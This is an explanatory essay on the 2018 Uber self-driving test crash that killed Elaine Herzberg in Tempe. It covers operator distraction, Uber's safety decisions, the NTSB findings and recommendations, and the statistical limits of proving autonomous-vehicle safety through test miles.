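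Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In the car's video, Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same time of night found that people could see much better than the recording suggests. Four days after the crash, Tempe police put an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle near the median and drove the Volvo toward her. The officer driving could see her from 637 feet away, but she was easier to spot than Herzberg because the car was moving at 5 mph and the driver knew what to look for. More usefully, the NTSB separately checked sight lines and found no obstruction between the operator's seat and Herzberg at any time in the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

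An attentive driver might still have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was coming out of a long curve, where drivers usually watch their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered the moment when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or within 3.5 seconds of when the car's sensors first detected her. It put the time available to notice her and start responding at 2 to 4 seconds.

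Those figures look conservative. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop requires from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one that keeps its speed. By the NTSB's braking figure, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, and 2 seconds before impact it was still more than 120 feet away. The last moment to brake was probably closer to 1.2 seconds before impact, which gives a driver leaving the curve about 2.7 seconds to start braking. Vasquez looked up about 1 second before impact, which was slightly too late even by this estimate, and she still had to react.

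The NTSB asked what an attentive driver could have done, but Vasquez was supervising a car that was supposed to brake by itself. An ordinary driver who sees someone in the road knows that nobody else will brake, whereas a test operator also has to decide whether the software has detected the person. Uber expected operators to intervene when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. An operator conscientiously following that guidance could have used up part of the 2.7 seconds waiting to see whether the car would slow down.

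An earlier alert might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was about to disengage, and she took control 3 seconds later. That was a routine handover, so she might have reacted faster in an emergency. Still, her response time suggests that an alert at the start of action suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have left her very little time. Volvo's collision warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have given her a better chance.

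### Automation complacency

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's prolonged distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited research showing the same problem in simulated industrial monitoring (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) and air traffic control (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001). Accident investigators have found it in aviation crashes and in the 1995 grounding of a passenger ship near Nantucket. The NTSB had also identified inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes involving driver-assistance systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

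Two of the findings it cites are particularly relevant to test driving. First, people are worse at detecting failures when an automated system seldom fails, so improving the software makes the operator less reliable. This is a problem for developers, because the operator is there mainly to catch the rare failures that remain. Second, complacency is milder when the task is simple, and Uber had made the operator's task more complicated a few months before the crash.

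Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the dashboard tablet, which made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it test more cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the passenger seat and switched to the solo role on October 25, 2017.

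A second person might not have spotted Herzberg in time, especially while typing notes. But the NTSB points out that a colleague also reminds the operator of her responsibilities. Vasquez seems unlikely to have watched a television show for half an hour with a coworker in the next seat, so that reminder might have helped more than having a second person watch the road.

Complacency explains why an operator's gaze might drift after 20 uneventful minutes better than it explains why she would start a show before the car had left for the public road, knowing that phones were forbidden. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed her behavior to having already completed the same route 73 times without a crash. Those trips could have convinced her that the car didn't need much watching, so complacency may also have contributed to a deliberate choice. But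 the NTSB had no direct evidence of what she thought, so this remains an inference from her record and from research on other people.

Landsberg also applied the term to Uber's managers, who removed the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well. Their supervision of the remaining operators fits it too. Managers could have used the in-car video to see who was using a phone, but they checked it infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's policy was to dismiss people for this, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. With so little checking, others probably went unnoticed.

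Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had no disciplinary record. Uber had given her an award for her professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017, but those criteria did not measure whether she watched the road.

When testing resumed, Uber put two people in every car again and required the one behind the wheel to do nothing but monitor the driving. A new camera system sounded a chime if that person looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited operators to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2. These changes were sensible, and the camera probably did the most to fix the failure in Tempe, because catching a distracted operator no longer depended on a manager deciding to look at old video. The chime could get operators to face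 the road, but the system couldn't detect whether they were paying attention to what was there. The NTSB said only that the changes began to address the problem.

Removing the operator eliminates complacency behind the wheel, but also whatever protection that person provided. Uber sold its own self-driving division in 2020, but GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes tests by Uber and its partner, the developer Nuro, on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such cars may still have remote assistants, but nobody inside is ready to brake, so the automatic safeguards have to work without a driver's help.

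### The criminal case and the "moral crumple zone"

Maricopa County prosecutors initially handed the case to Yavapai County because they had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In 2019, Yavapai County prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but recommended further investigation of the operator, Vasquez. Maricopa County then took the case back, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony.

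The operator eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment. NHPR reported that it was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, had asked for only six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame, particularly for sending her out without a second employee, saying, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen."

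The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over what it did. This protects the technology and the company that built it.

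Uber wrote the emergency rules, which withheld braking and relied on the operator to intervene without alerting her. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking system, removed the second operator and seldom checked the video of its operators. It also gave her the task of monitoring an automated system, which research had long shown people do badly. Yet prosecutors charged only her. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days of the crash, but it never had to defend its decisions in a criminal court.

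The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, in effect answered Elish's argument when she told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The argument is most persuasive when operators couldn't have understood or prevented what the machine did, but Vasquez could have stopped the car at any time by pressing the brake. She did not need to understand the software to see a person in a lit road, and streaming a television show was her own choice. Excusing that choice completely would also be risky for other road users, since a test program that relies on human operators needs them to take the job seriously.

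This reply is convincing about Vasquez's responsibility, but it does little to clear Uber. An operator can be at fault for looking away while her employer is at fault for making that likely and having nothing else ready to stop the car. The NTSB's statement of cause includes both, listing the operator's inattention first, followed by three failures at Uber. It is harder to hold both responsible under criminal law, because prosecutors must prove that a specific defendant committed a specific offense, and a series of questionable engineering and staffing decisions is hard to charge as one. Vasquez's plea avoided a trial, so no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

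## Whether the crash could have been foreseen

Whether anyone could have foreseen the crash depends on how narrowly one describes it. It was easy to predict that somebody would eventually cross one of Uber's test routes away from a crosswalk, and people at Uber did. Nobody could have predicted that a woman would walk a red bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 that Sunday evening.

### What Uber knew about midblock crossings

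By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, or about 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. Operators, including Vasquez, said they encountered jaywalkers while the car was driving itself, "routinely" according to the factual part of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to its analysis. The difference hardly matters here, because Uber's Tempe center employed 254 operators, and if each had encountered someone crossing midblock only once a month, the fleet would still have had about eight such encounters a day.

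Uber also trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, even though its prediction software had no goal for jaywalking pedestrians. In the second week of training, operators drove on a closed course where motorized dummies stood in for pedestrians, and they practiced scanning for jaywalkers and people on crosswalks.

The road also hinted that people might cross there. The median beside the crash site was about 71 feet wide and had an X-shaped pattern of red brick that looked like a footpath. It also had four signs telling people not to cross, two of them facing the northbound lanes within 130 feet of where Herzberg was hit. Cities don't usually put up such signs where nobody wants to cross. Uber's detailed maps of its routes included signs and curbs, so the company probably had these signs in its data, although the NTSB doesn't discuss that. After the crash, Tempe replaced the bricks with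 rocks and added signs that people on the median could read.

The NTSB concluded that midblock crossing "should be an anticipated safety risk when testing in urban environments". Its vice chairman, Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement.

### The case for calling it unforeseeable

No pedestrian had been reported killed or injured on this stretch of North Mill Avenue in the previous ten years. But the stretch is only about 700 feet long, few people walked there, and the record doesn't include how many crossed the road. When the city counted for 24 hours in June 2018, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, and a nearby musical event had probably raised the numbers. With so few pedestrians, the lack of reported deaths or injuries is weak evidence of what a test car should be ready for. It does suggest that someone looking for the most dangerous places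 on Uber's routes would not have started here.

Most of the circumstances of the crash were common, which weakens a second argument, that their combination was unusual. The woman was on foot with a bicycle at her side, in darkness and away from a crosswalk. Landsberg cited figures showing that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in darkness and over 70 percent happen between intersections. Even with the least possible overlap, roughly 45 percent of the deaths (75 + 70 − 100) must involve both. Only the bicycle was uncommon, and people pushing bicycles are not especially rare.

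Uber's past experience provides a better defense. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, even though operators repeatedly encountered jaywalkers. The software could also predict some midblock crossings from a person's movement, so Uber might have believed, with some reason, that its cars could handle jaywalkers. The failure in Tempe involved a narrower problem, the software's changing labels for the pedestrian, and the NTSB presents no evidence that anyone at Uber had seen changing labels cause trouble before.

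This defense is partly right, since knowing about a hazard is different from knowing how a particular program will mishandle it. But Uber had a closed course and dummies that could cross a road, so it had the means to find out. The NTSB doesn't report whether Uber ever tested the software against a dummy pushing a bicycle at night.

### Four ways to miss an input

A gap in a system's design or training data can arise in at least four ways:

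- Nobody knows about the situation yet. Software trained in 2010 could have had very few examples of the rental electric scooters that spread through American cities later in the decade.
- People know about it, but the software has no provision for it. Drivers in Pittsburgh, where Uber's self-driving group had its headquarters, often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. Local drivers know this custom, but a program based only on the traffic code would leave it out.
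- Familiar things appear in a new combination, like the construction worker in Koopman's example who holds the pole of a stop sign.
- Developers know that the system has a fault, but they have removed the backup that covered it. A family might tolerate an unreliable smoke alarm because there is another one down the hall, and then take that one down.

The Tempe crash certainly involved a known hazard. It is common knowledge that pedestrians sometimes cross midblock, but Uber's software did not include this as a possible goal, although the omission may have made no difference that night. If the training data contained few people walking bicycles, the unfamiliar combination might explain why the software mislabeled the pedestrian.

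The crash is best explained by a known fault and a missing backup. Uber knew that its software misidentified objects, since its guidance to operators and its braking delay both allowed for such mistakes. It still tested with Volvo's automatic braking switched off and without a second operator. This explanation applies whichever software fault mattered most.

### Why the knowledge didn't change the design

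Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations also had to act as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Apparently nobody was responsible for comparing the situations operators encountered on the road with those the software could handle.

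Operators could report problems on the dashboard tablet, and Uber regularly reviewed segments of video from the car's cameras. But reports of single events are a poor way to find something missing from a design. If a jaywalker crossed and the car handled it, the operator had little reason to report it. Someone would have had to compare the list of hazards in operator training with the list of goals in the prediction software and notice that only the training list included jaywalking.

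Alternatively, the engineers may have known about the gap and decided to accept it for the time being. The software could predict some midblock crossings, which suggests that somebody had thought about them. The NTSB does not trace how the decision was made. If the engineers knew, Uber still needed someone with the authority to ask whether the cars should be testing at 45 mph in the meantime. A head of operations was badly placed to do that, because operations departments want cars on the road.

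Uber often failed to apply the safety rules it had. Its policy called for drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one, and her supervisor, who came to the scene, did not ask her to. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her, so this lapse didn't contribute to the crash.

After the crash, Uber commissioned an outside review and conducted its own. It then set up a safety department under a new head with long experience in the field. Uber moved operator training and operational safety into that department, which made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

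Uber also began building a safety management system, a formal method of managing risk that is standard in aviation. It has four parts: written policies, a process for identifying and controlling risks, continual checks that the controls work, and training and communication. Of these, the checks might have helped most before the crash, since managers seldom looked at the in-car video. Uber expected the system to take four or five years to build.

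### Planning for failures that nobody has listed

The NTSB's main argument holds even if Uber could not have foreseen Herzberg's crossing. An unfinished system is bound to make mistakes, so developers have to assume that it will fail in ways they haven't identified, and build in several safeguards to keep such a failure from causing a collision. On a public road, those safeguards also protect people who never agreed to take part in the test.

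Some invented numbers show why the layers matter. Suppose the software fails to respond to one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, factory emergency braking fails in one such case in 10, and an attentive operator fails in one case in 20. If these failures are independent, all three happen together once in 200,000 crossings (1,000 × 10 × 20). Without the factory braking, the software and the operator both fail once in 20,000 crossings. If the operator then misses a third of the hazards because she is looking at a phone, both fail once in 3,000 crossings, which is more than 60 times the original risk even though the software is the same.

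Real safety layers are not fully independent. Darkness can make it harder for both cameras and people to see, and an operator pays less attention when the software seldom fails. Multiplying the layers' failure rates therefore overstates the protection, which is a reason to add more layers and check that each one works.

The protections the NTSB called for were already known before the Tempe crash. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, and Uber had put a second person in every test car until a few months earlier. Hindsight can make this standard too easy to apply, because after any crash an investigator can name another layer that would have helped, but that concern is weaker in this case.

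### Rival explanations

The timeline of the software's changing labels is strong evidence that the crash was a failure of technology, and much of the press coverage in November 2019 treated it that way. NPR's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) is typical. But a technical limit explains only why the software failed, and Uber was testing the software because it wasn't finished.

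Prosecutors argued that the operator was negligent, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause also begins with her. The best evidence is the video of her looking away from the road. Her inattention explains why the last safeguard failed, but not why Uber depended on it so heavily.

The NTSB attributed Uber's part in the crash to its poor safety culture. The board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), reached the same conclusion in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony to a Senate committee, and expressed concern about the safety cultures of other developers doing similar tests. This explanation connects facts that otherwise look unrelated, such as the unwatched videos, the skipped drug tests and the part-time safety manager. But investigators who look for a poor safety culture after a death will usually find some evidence of one. The NTSB did not compare Uber's organization with those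 of its competitors, so it is hard to know whether Uber was unusually careless or was investigated only because it was unlucky.

Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Ethan Douglas, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told the Associated Press that without mandatory standards there would always be companies that "skimp on safety", as NPR reported. The best evidence for it is Uber's explanation that using one operator per car let it test more cars. However, the NTSB reports no deadline, budget or instruction that put speed ahead of safety, so the pressure is mostly an inference from the decision to use one operator.

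These explanations are compatible, and the safety-culture explanation is the broadest. It can include the technical limit and the operator's negligence, because a well-run test program would have planned for both. Commercial pressure may explain why the safety culture was weak, but there is much less evidence for that.

### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations. It can't enforce them, but it tracks and rates the responses. Most of the ratings below come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page updated in April 2026, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Uber's rating comes from an interview with Sumwalt published by Aurora (2021), the developer that bought Uber's self-driving group.

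| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Require a safety self-assessment report from anyone testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including the plans for monitoring operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing risk | Open, awaiting response |
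| Arizona | Set up a group of experts to judge the applications | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt both of the Arizona measures | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish its safety management system | Closed, exceeds recommended action |

Sumwalt told Aurora that only five other highway recommendations had received the same rating as Uber's since 2010, and he credited Uber with promoting safety management across the industry as well as adopting it. The interview, from June 2021, describes the recommendation as recently closed, but the NTSB gives a closing date of April 26, 2024. If the earlier date is right, the board gave its top rating after Uber had sold the division and well before Uber had expected to finish the system.

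NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, declined to make the reports mandatory. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* reports that NHTSA's acting administrator, James Owens, had already told the Senate that the agency would set standards once the technology had been proven, and would go slowly to avoid stifling innovation. In a letter to the board, NHTSA (2020) also said that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety information in such reports, and that voluntary disclosure was the fastest way to achieve transparency and safety.

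The lack of agreement is a reasonable excuse for not grading the reports but a weaker one for not collecting them, since regulators could learn from them while working out how to assess them. Voluntary disclosure had also produced few reports. In 2019, the NTSB counted 16 companies that had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change its rules for other companies. When the NTSB finished its investigation, any other developer with an operator in the car could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania issued new guidance in 2018, which officials said the crash had strongly influenced. It asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two operators or one with enhanced training. The guidance was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied for a permit, and the state asked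 each for more information before approving its application.

Later federal proposals go part of the way toward what the NTSB wanted. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary program for evaluating automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. In February 2026, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full committee, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

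A compulsory safety case would be close to the report the NTSB asked for. But Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft of the bill let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, which would leave out the independent evaluation. The draft also barred states from regulating vehicles with a safety case on file, which could have stopped Arizona from adopting the kind of review the board had recommended.

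By July 2026, the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules could require a car to yield to someone crossing midblock without requiring its developer to have a safety manager or a second way to stop the car when the software makes a mistake.

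## Why test driving cannot reveal every rare situation

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times without killing anyone. One way to find unknown faults is to keep driving like this, fix whatever goes wrong, and release the car when nothing does. But a fleet must drive an enormous distance without a death before anyone can conclude that deaths are rare. There may also be so many kinds of dangerous situation that fixing the ones found in testing barely reduces the danger.

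### What a clean record can rule out

Under the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

Suppose 100 patients take a drug and none has a seizure. The upper bound on the risk is 3/100, or 3 percent. If the true risk were 3 percent, the chance that all 100 patients avoided a seizure would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher risk would make zero seizures even less likely. In general, the bound is the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors have discussed the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

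The true rate may be far below the bound. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which are so rare that a million tickets will probably not include one. If a million tickets all lost, the rule of three would show only that the chance of a jackpot is below about 3 in a million. The actual chance in the American Powerball lottery is 1 in 292 million.

Uber's 50,000 trips covered about 560,000 miles. With no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/560,000, or about 540 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for American drivers was 1.09 in 2013 and has stayed below 1.5 since. Uber's record before the crash was therefore compatible with a car nearly 500 times as deadly as an ordinary one or with one safer than average.

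Even this bound applies to the software and its operators together. Trips before autumn 2017 had two employees in the car, so they did not test the single-operator arrangement in use at the time of the crash.

Herzberg's death is more informative than the earlier trips without a death. At the 2013 fatality rate, 560,000 miles of ordinary driving would have only about a 0.6 percent chance of producing a death, which suggests that Uber's testing was more dangerous than ordinary driving. But Uber also tested on other routes, and singling out this loop because someone died there overestimates the danger.

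### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Their formula is the exact version of the rule of three. With one death, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles.

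Measuring a fleet's death rate takes much more driving than putting a bound on it. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so the fleet would need to record about 96 deaths before anyone could estimate its rate to within 20 percent, which is not a reasonable requirement for a safety test.

The table gives RAND's results for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The last column updates them using a pace of 4 million miles a week, which the driverless taxi company Waymo has reported exceeding.

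| What the fleet must show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles | 100 cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| Its actual death rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| Death rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 54 years |

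(The last row allows for a one-in-five chance that the test misses the improvement.)

RAND assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which was generous in 2016, when Google had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million test miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system safety mailing list, agrees with RAND's conclusion but points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could prove before release, and a developer with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released its product.

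The smallest of the three figures is now within reach. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If a fleet had driven that far without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in 2013. But the human rate includes highways, country roads and motorcycles, so it isn't an ideal comparison for taxis that mostly use city streets.

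Developers can also learn from less serious events, which are more common. RAND calculated that a fleet needs to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. But minor crashes can have different causes from fatal ones. In most of Uber's earlier incidents, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, so developers could learn little from them about how the software would handle a pedestrian.

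### The heavy tail

Even with a perfectly measured crash rate, developers can't tell from the rate alone whether more test driving would lower it. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and its developer drives a billion test miles and then fixes every problem it found.

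In one hypothetical case, there are 100 types of surprise, and each occurs on average once every 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, the fleet meets each type about 10 times, so the developer almost certainly sees them all. If the developer's fixes for them work, the car is then nearly free of surprises.

In the other scenario, there are 100,000 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The fleet still meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different types, so it sees only about 1 percent of the types. Fixing that 1 percent increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

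The world with 100,000 types of event has a heavy tail, meaning that many types are each rare but together common enough to matter. More driving barely helps, because the fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles to see even half of the types. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 300 years.

Reality is probably a mixture. Suppose half of all surprises come from a list of 100 types and the other half from a list of 100,000. After a billion miles and a round of fixes, the average distance between surprises would double to about 2 million miles, then almost stop improving. Developers could easily mistake the early gains for a lasting trend. In his June 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warned that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety simply by driving, failing and fixing.

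### Estimating what nobody has seen

During the test, the total number of surprises is about the same in both of Koopman's worlds, so it can't show the developer which one the car is in. The number of repeats can. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way of using this information while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of an unseen type is

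(number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of events seen).

This works because the next surprise on the road, compared with a list of 1,000 earlier ones, is in almost the same position as a surprise picked at random from that list and compared with the other 999. The picked surprise is new only if its type occurs exactly once on the list, and the chance of that is the number of one-time types divided by 1,000.

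| After 1 billion test miles | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types seen at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Types seen exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | Near 0 | About 0.99 |
| Average miles between surprises after fixes | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

A developer with an estimate near 0.99 should expect almost every future surprise to be new and not count on more test driving to find them all.

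Software testers already use the method. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, replies that testers can at least estimate how likely the next input is to reveal something new. He treats a program's different behaviors like species in an ecologist's survey. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, since an error would itself be a new species.

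To apply this to cars, somebody must notice and record each surprise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises drug researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If a car mislabels a pedestrian five times but still passes safely, an operator may report nothing, and the surprise will be missing from the list however often it happened.

### How combinations multiply

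It is also hard to decide what counts as one type of situation. The number of possible types grows quickly as developers add detail. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives the example of a test car at a T-junction. The car turns left or goes straight, there is oncoming traffic or there isn't, and a pedestrian is crossing or isn't. These three features, with two options each, produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, and one test drive covers one of them.

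In general, *k* yes-or-no features produce 2ᵏ situations. Ten features give 1,024, twenty give about a million, and thirty give just over a billion, more than one for every mile of Koopman's imaginary test. Even an ordinary feature, such as darkness, a second lane, a missing crosswalk or a bicycle, doubles the number of combinations.

This calculation exaggerates the problem. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking on a road with only one lane, and *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* arranges features in a tree to exclude them. Many others make no difference to how a car should drive. A fault may also depend on only a few features. With thirty features, there are 1,740 ways to fix the values of two of them and 32,480 ways to fix the values of three. Since one drive covers many of these pairs and triples, a developer could plausibly test every pair and triple.

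Such a test still covers only features that somebody has thought to list. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) proposes ways to measure how fully a collection of test scenarios covers a set of driving conditions and recorded data. In an experiment with more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, coverage reached 100 percent under certain conditions. But the paper leaves to future research how to measure whether the driving data itself is complete, which matters most for situations nobody has recorded.

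The choice of categories also affects the Good-Turing estimate. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 broad types. For its more than 150 crashes with reported injuries, the estimate would be close to zero even if a few types had occurred only once. But if the categories described the weather, the road and each person's movements in enough detail, every crash would be in its own category, and the estimate from the same crashes would be 1.

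Uber would have had the same difficulty. If "pedestrian crossing midblock" counted as one type of situation, its cars had met it many times before Herzberg stepped off the median, but "person pushing a bicycle across several lanes at night, away from a crosswalk" might have been new. The software's failure suggests that the narrower category was closer to the right one, though that is much easier to see after the crash.

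Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend Good-Turing estimation to situations a system has seen only a few times. They divided activities in data from wearable motion sensors finely by orientation and intensity, and found that situations with fewer than five examples made up about 95 percent of the probability. They found about the same share in records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis.

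The match is less impressive than it sounds, because dividing 275 admissions among many diagnoses will leave most with only a few cases. The result illustrates how easily a small dataset can have too few cases for detailed categories, but we can't use it to estimate what share of driving situations a fleet has missed after hundreds of millions of miles.

Pal and colleagues also show that a system's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on well-covered and thinly covered situations, weighted by how often each occurs. A system that is 99 percent accurate on both is 99 percent accurate overall, even if 95 percent of situations are thinly covered. The danger therefore depends on how well the system handles situations it has rarely or never encountered.

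### Whether one fix repairs many types

Koopman's example of 100,000 types of rare situation assumes that each fix repairs only one type. This assumption is the most questionable part of the example, because machine learning is useful only when what a system learns from some cases also works on others.

The results depend heavily on this assumption. If each fix also repaired 99 related types, the 100,000 types would behave like 1,000 groups, each appearing about once every billion miles. A billion-mile test would reveal about 63 percent of the groups, and the average distance between surprises after the fixes would be 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. If each fix repaired 1,000 types, the results would be effectively the same as in the 100-type case.

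A type of rare situation should mean a set of situations that one fix addresses, so the size of the set depends on the fix. Uber could have added training images of people walking bicycles at night, but that might have helped with little else. Uber's later software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, which could improve predictions for many moving objects that it had trouble identifying.

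People seem to generalize in a similar way. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something seemed odd, then realized the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. He did not need experience of that exact situation because he was in the habit of slowing down when something looked wrong.

He is less confident about machines. He thinks the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and that retraining a system on a known problem may not fix it. He suspects that end-to-end systems make this worse, because engineers have trouble working out which training data will change an unwanted behavior, though he calls this speculation. His 2018 slide on the distribution of real-world surprises was titled "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and nobody seems to have established how heavy the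 tail is.

Recent fleet data suggest that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver on average, even if there is a heavy tail of rare situations. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen, and many of their crashes have familiar causes such as drinking, distraction and speeding. A car that avoids those causes can do much better overall while still failing in unusual situations. We can't tell from the crash rate alone whether the remaining failures have few enough causes for engineers to fix them all soon, or too many to ever finish.

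### New cities and new software

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, explains that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability. A fleet that expands into new cities and regularly updates its software may not meet these conditions.

A new city brings different roads and customs, and Koopman expects expansion to expose cars to more edge cases. Early results can also be misleading. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures, which count a different set of crashes, injury crashes in Austin were 84 percent below the human benchmark.

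A short clean record proves little. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes is about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. Atlanta's miles alone therefore can't show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there on this measure.

Experience from other cities is still relevant, however. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, and the newer markets of Austin and Atlanta both fall within that range. This suggests that much of what the system learned elsewhere carried over, at least for the more common kinds of crash.

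Software updates also make it uncertain whether miles driven with an earlier version still count as evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock noted that developers would need many millions of miles to verify each change in performance. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every three months, each version drives about 52 million miles. Even if no one died during those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be about 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the 2013 rate for human drivers.

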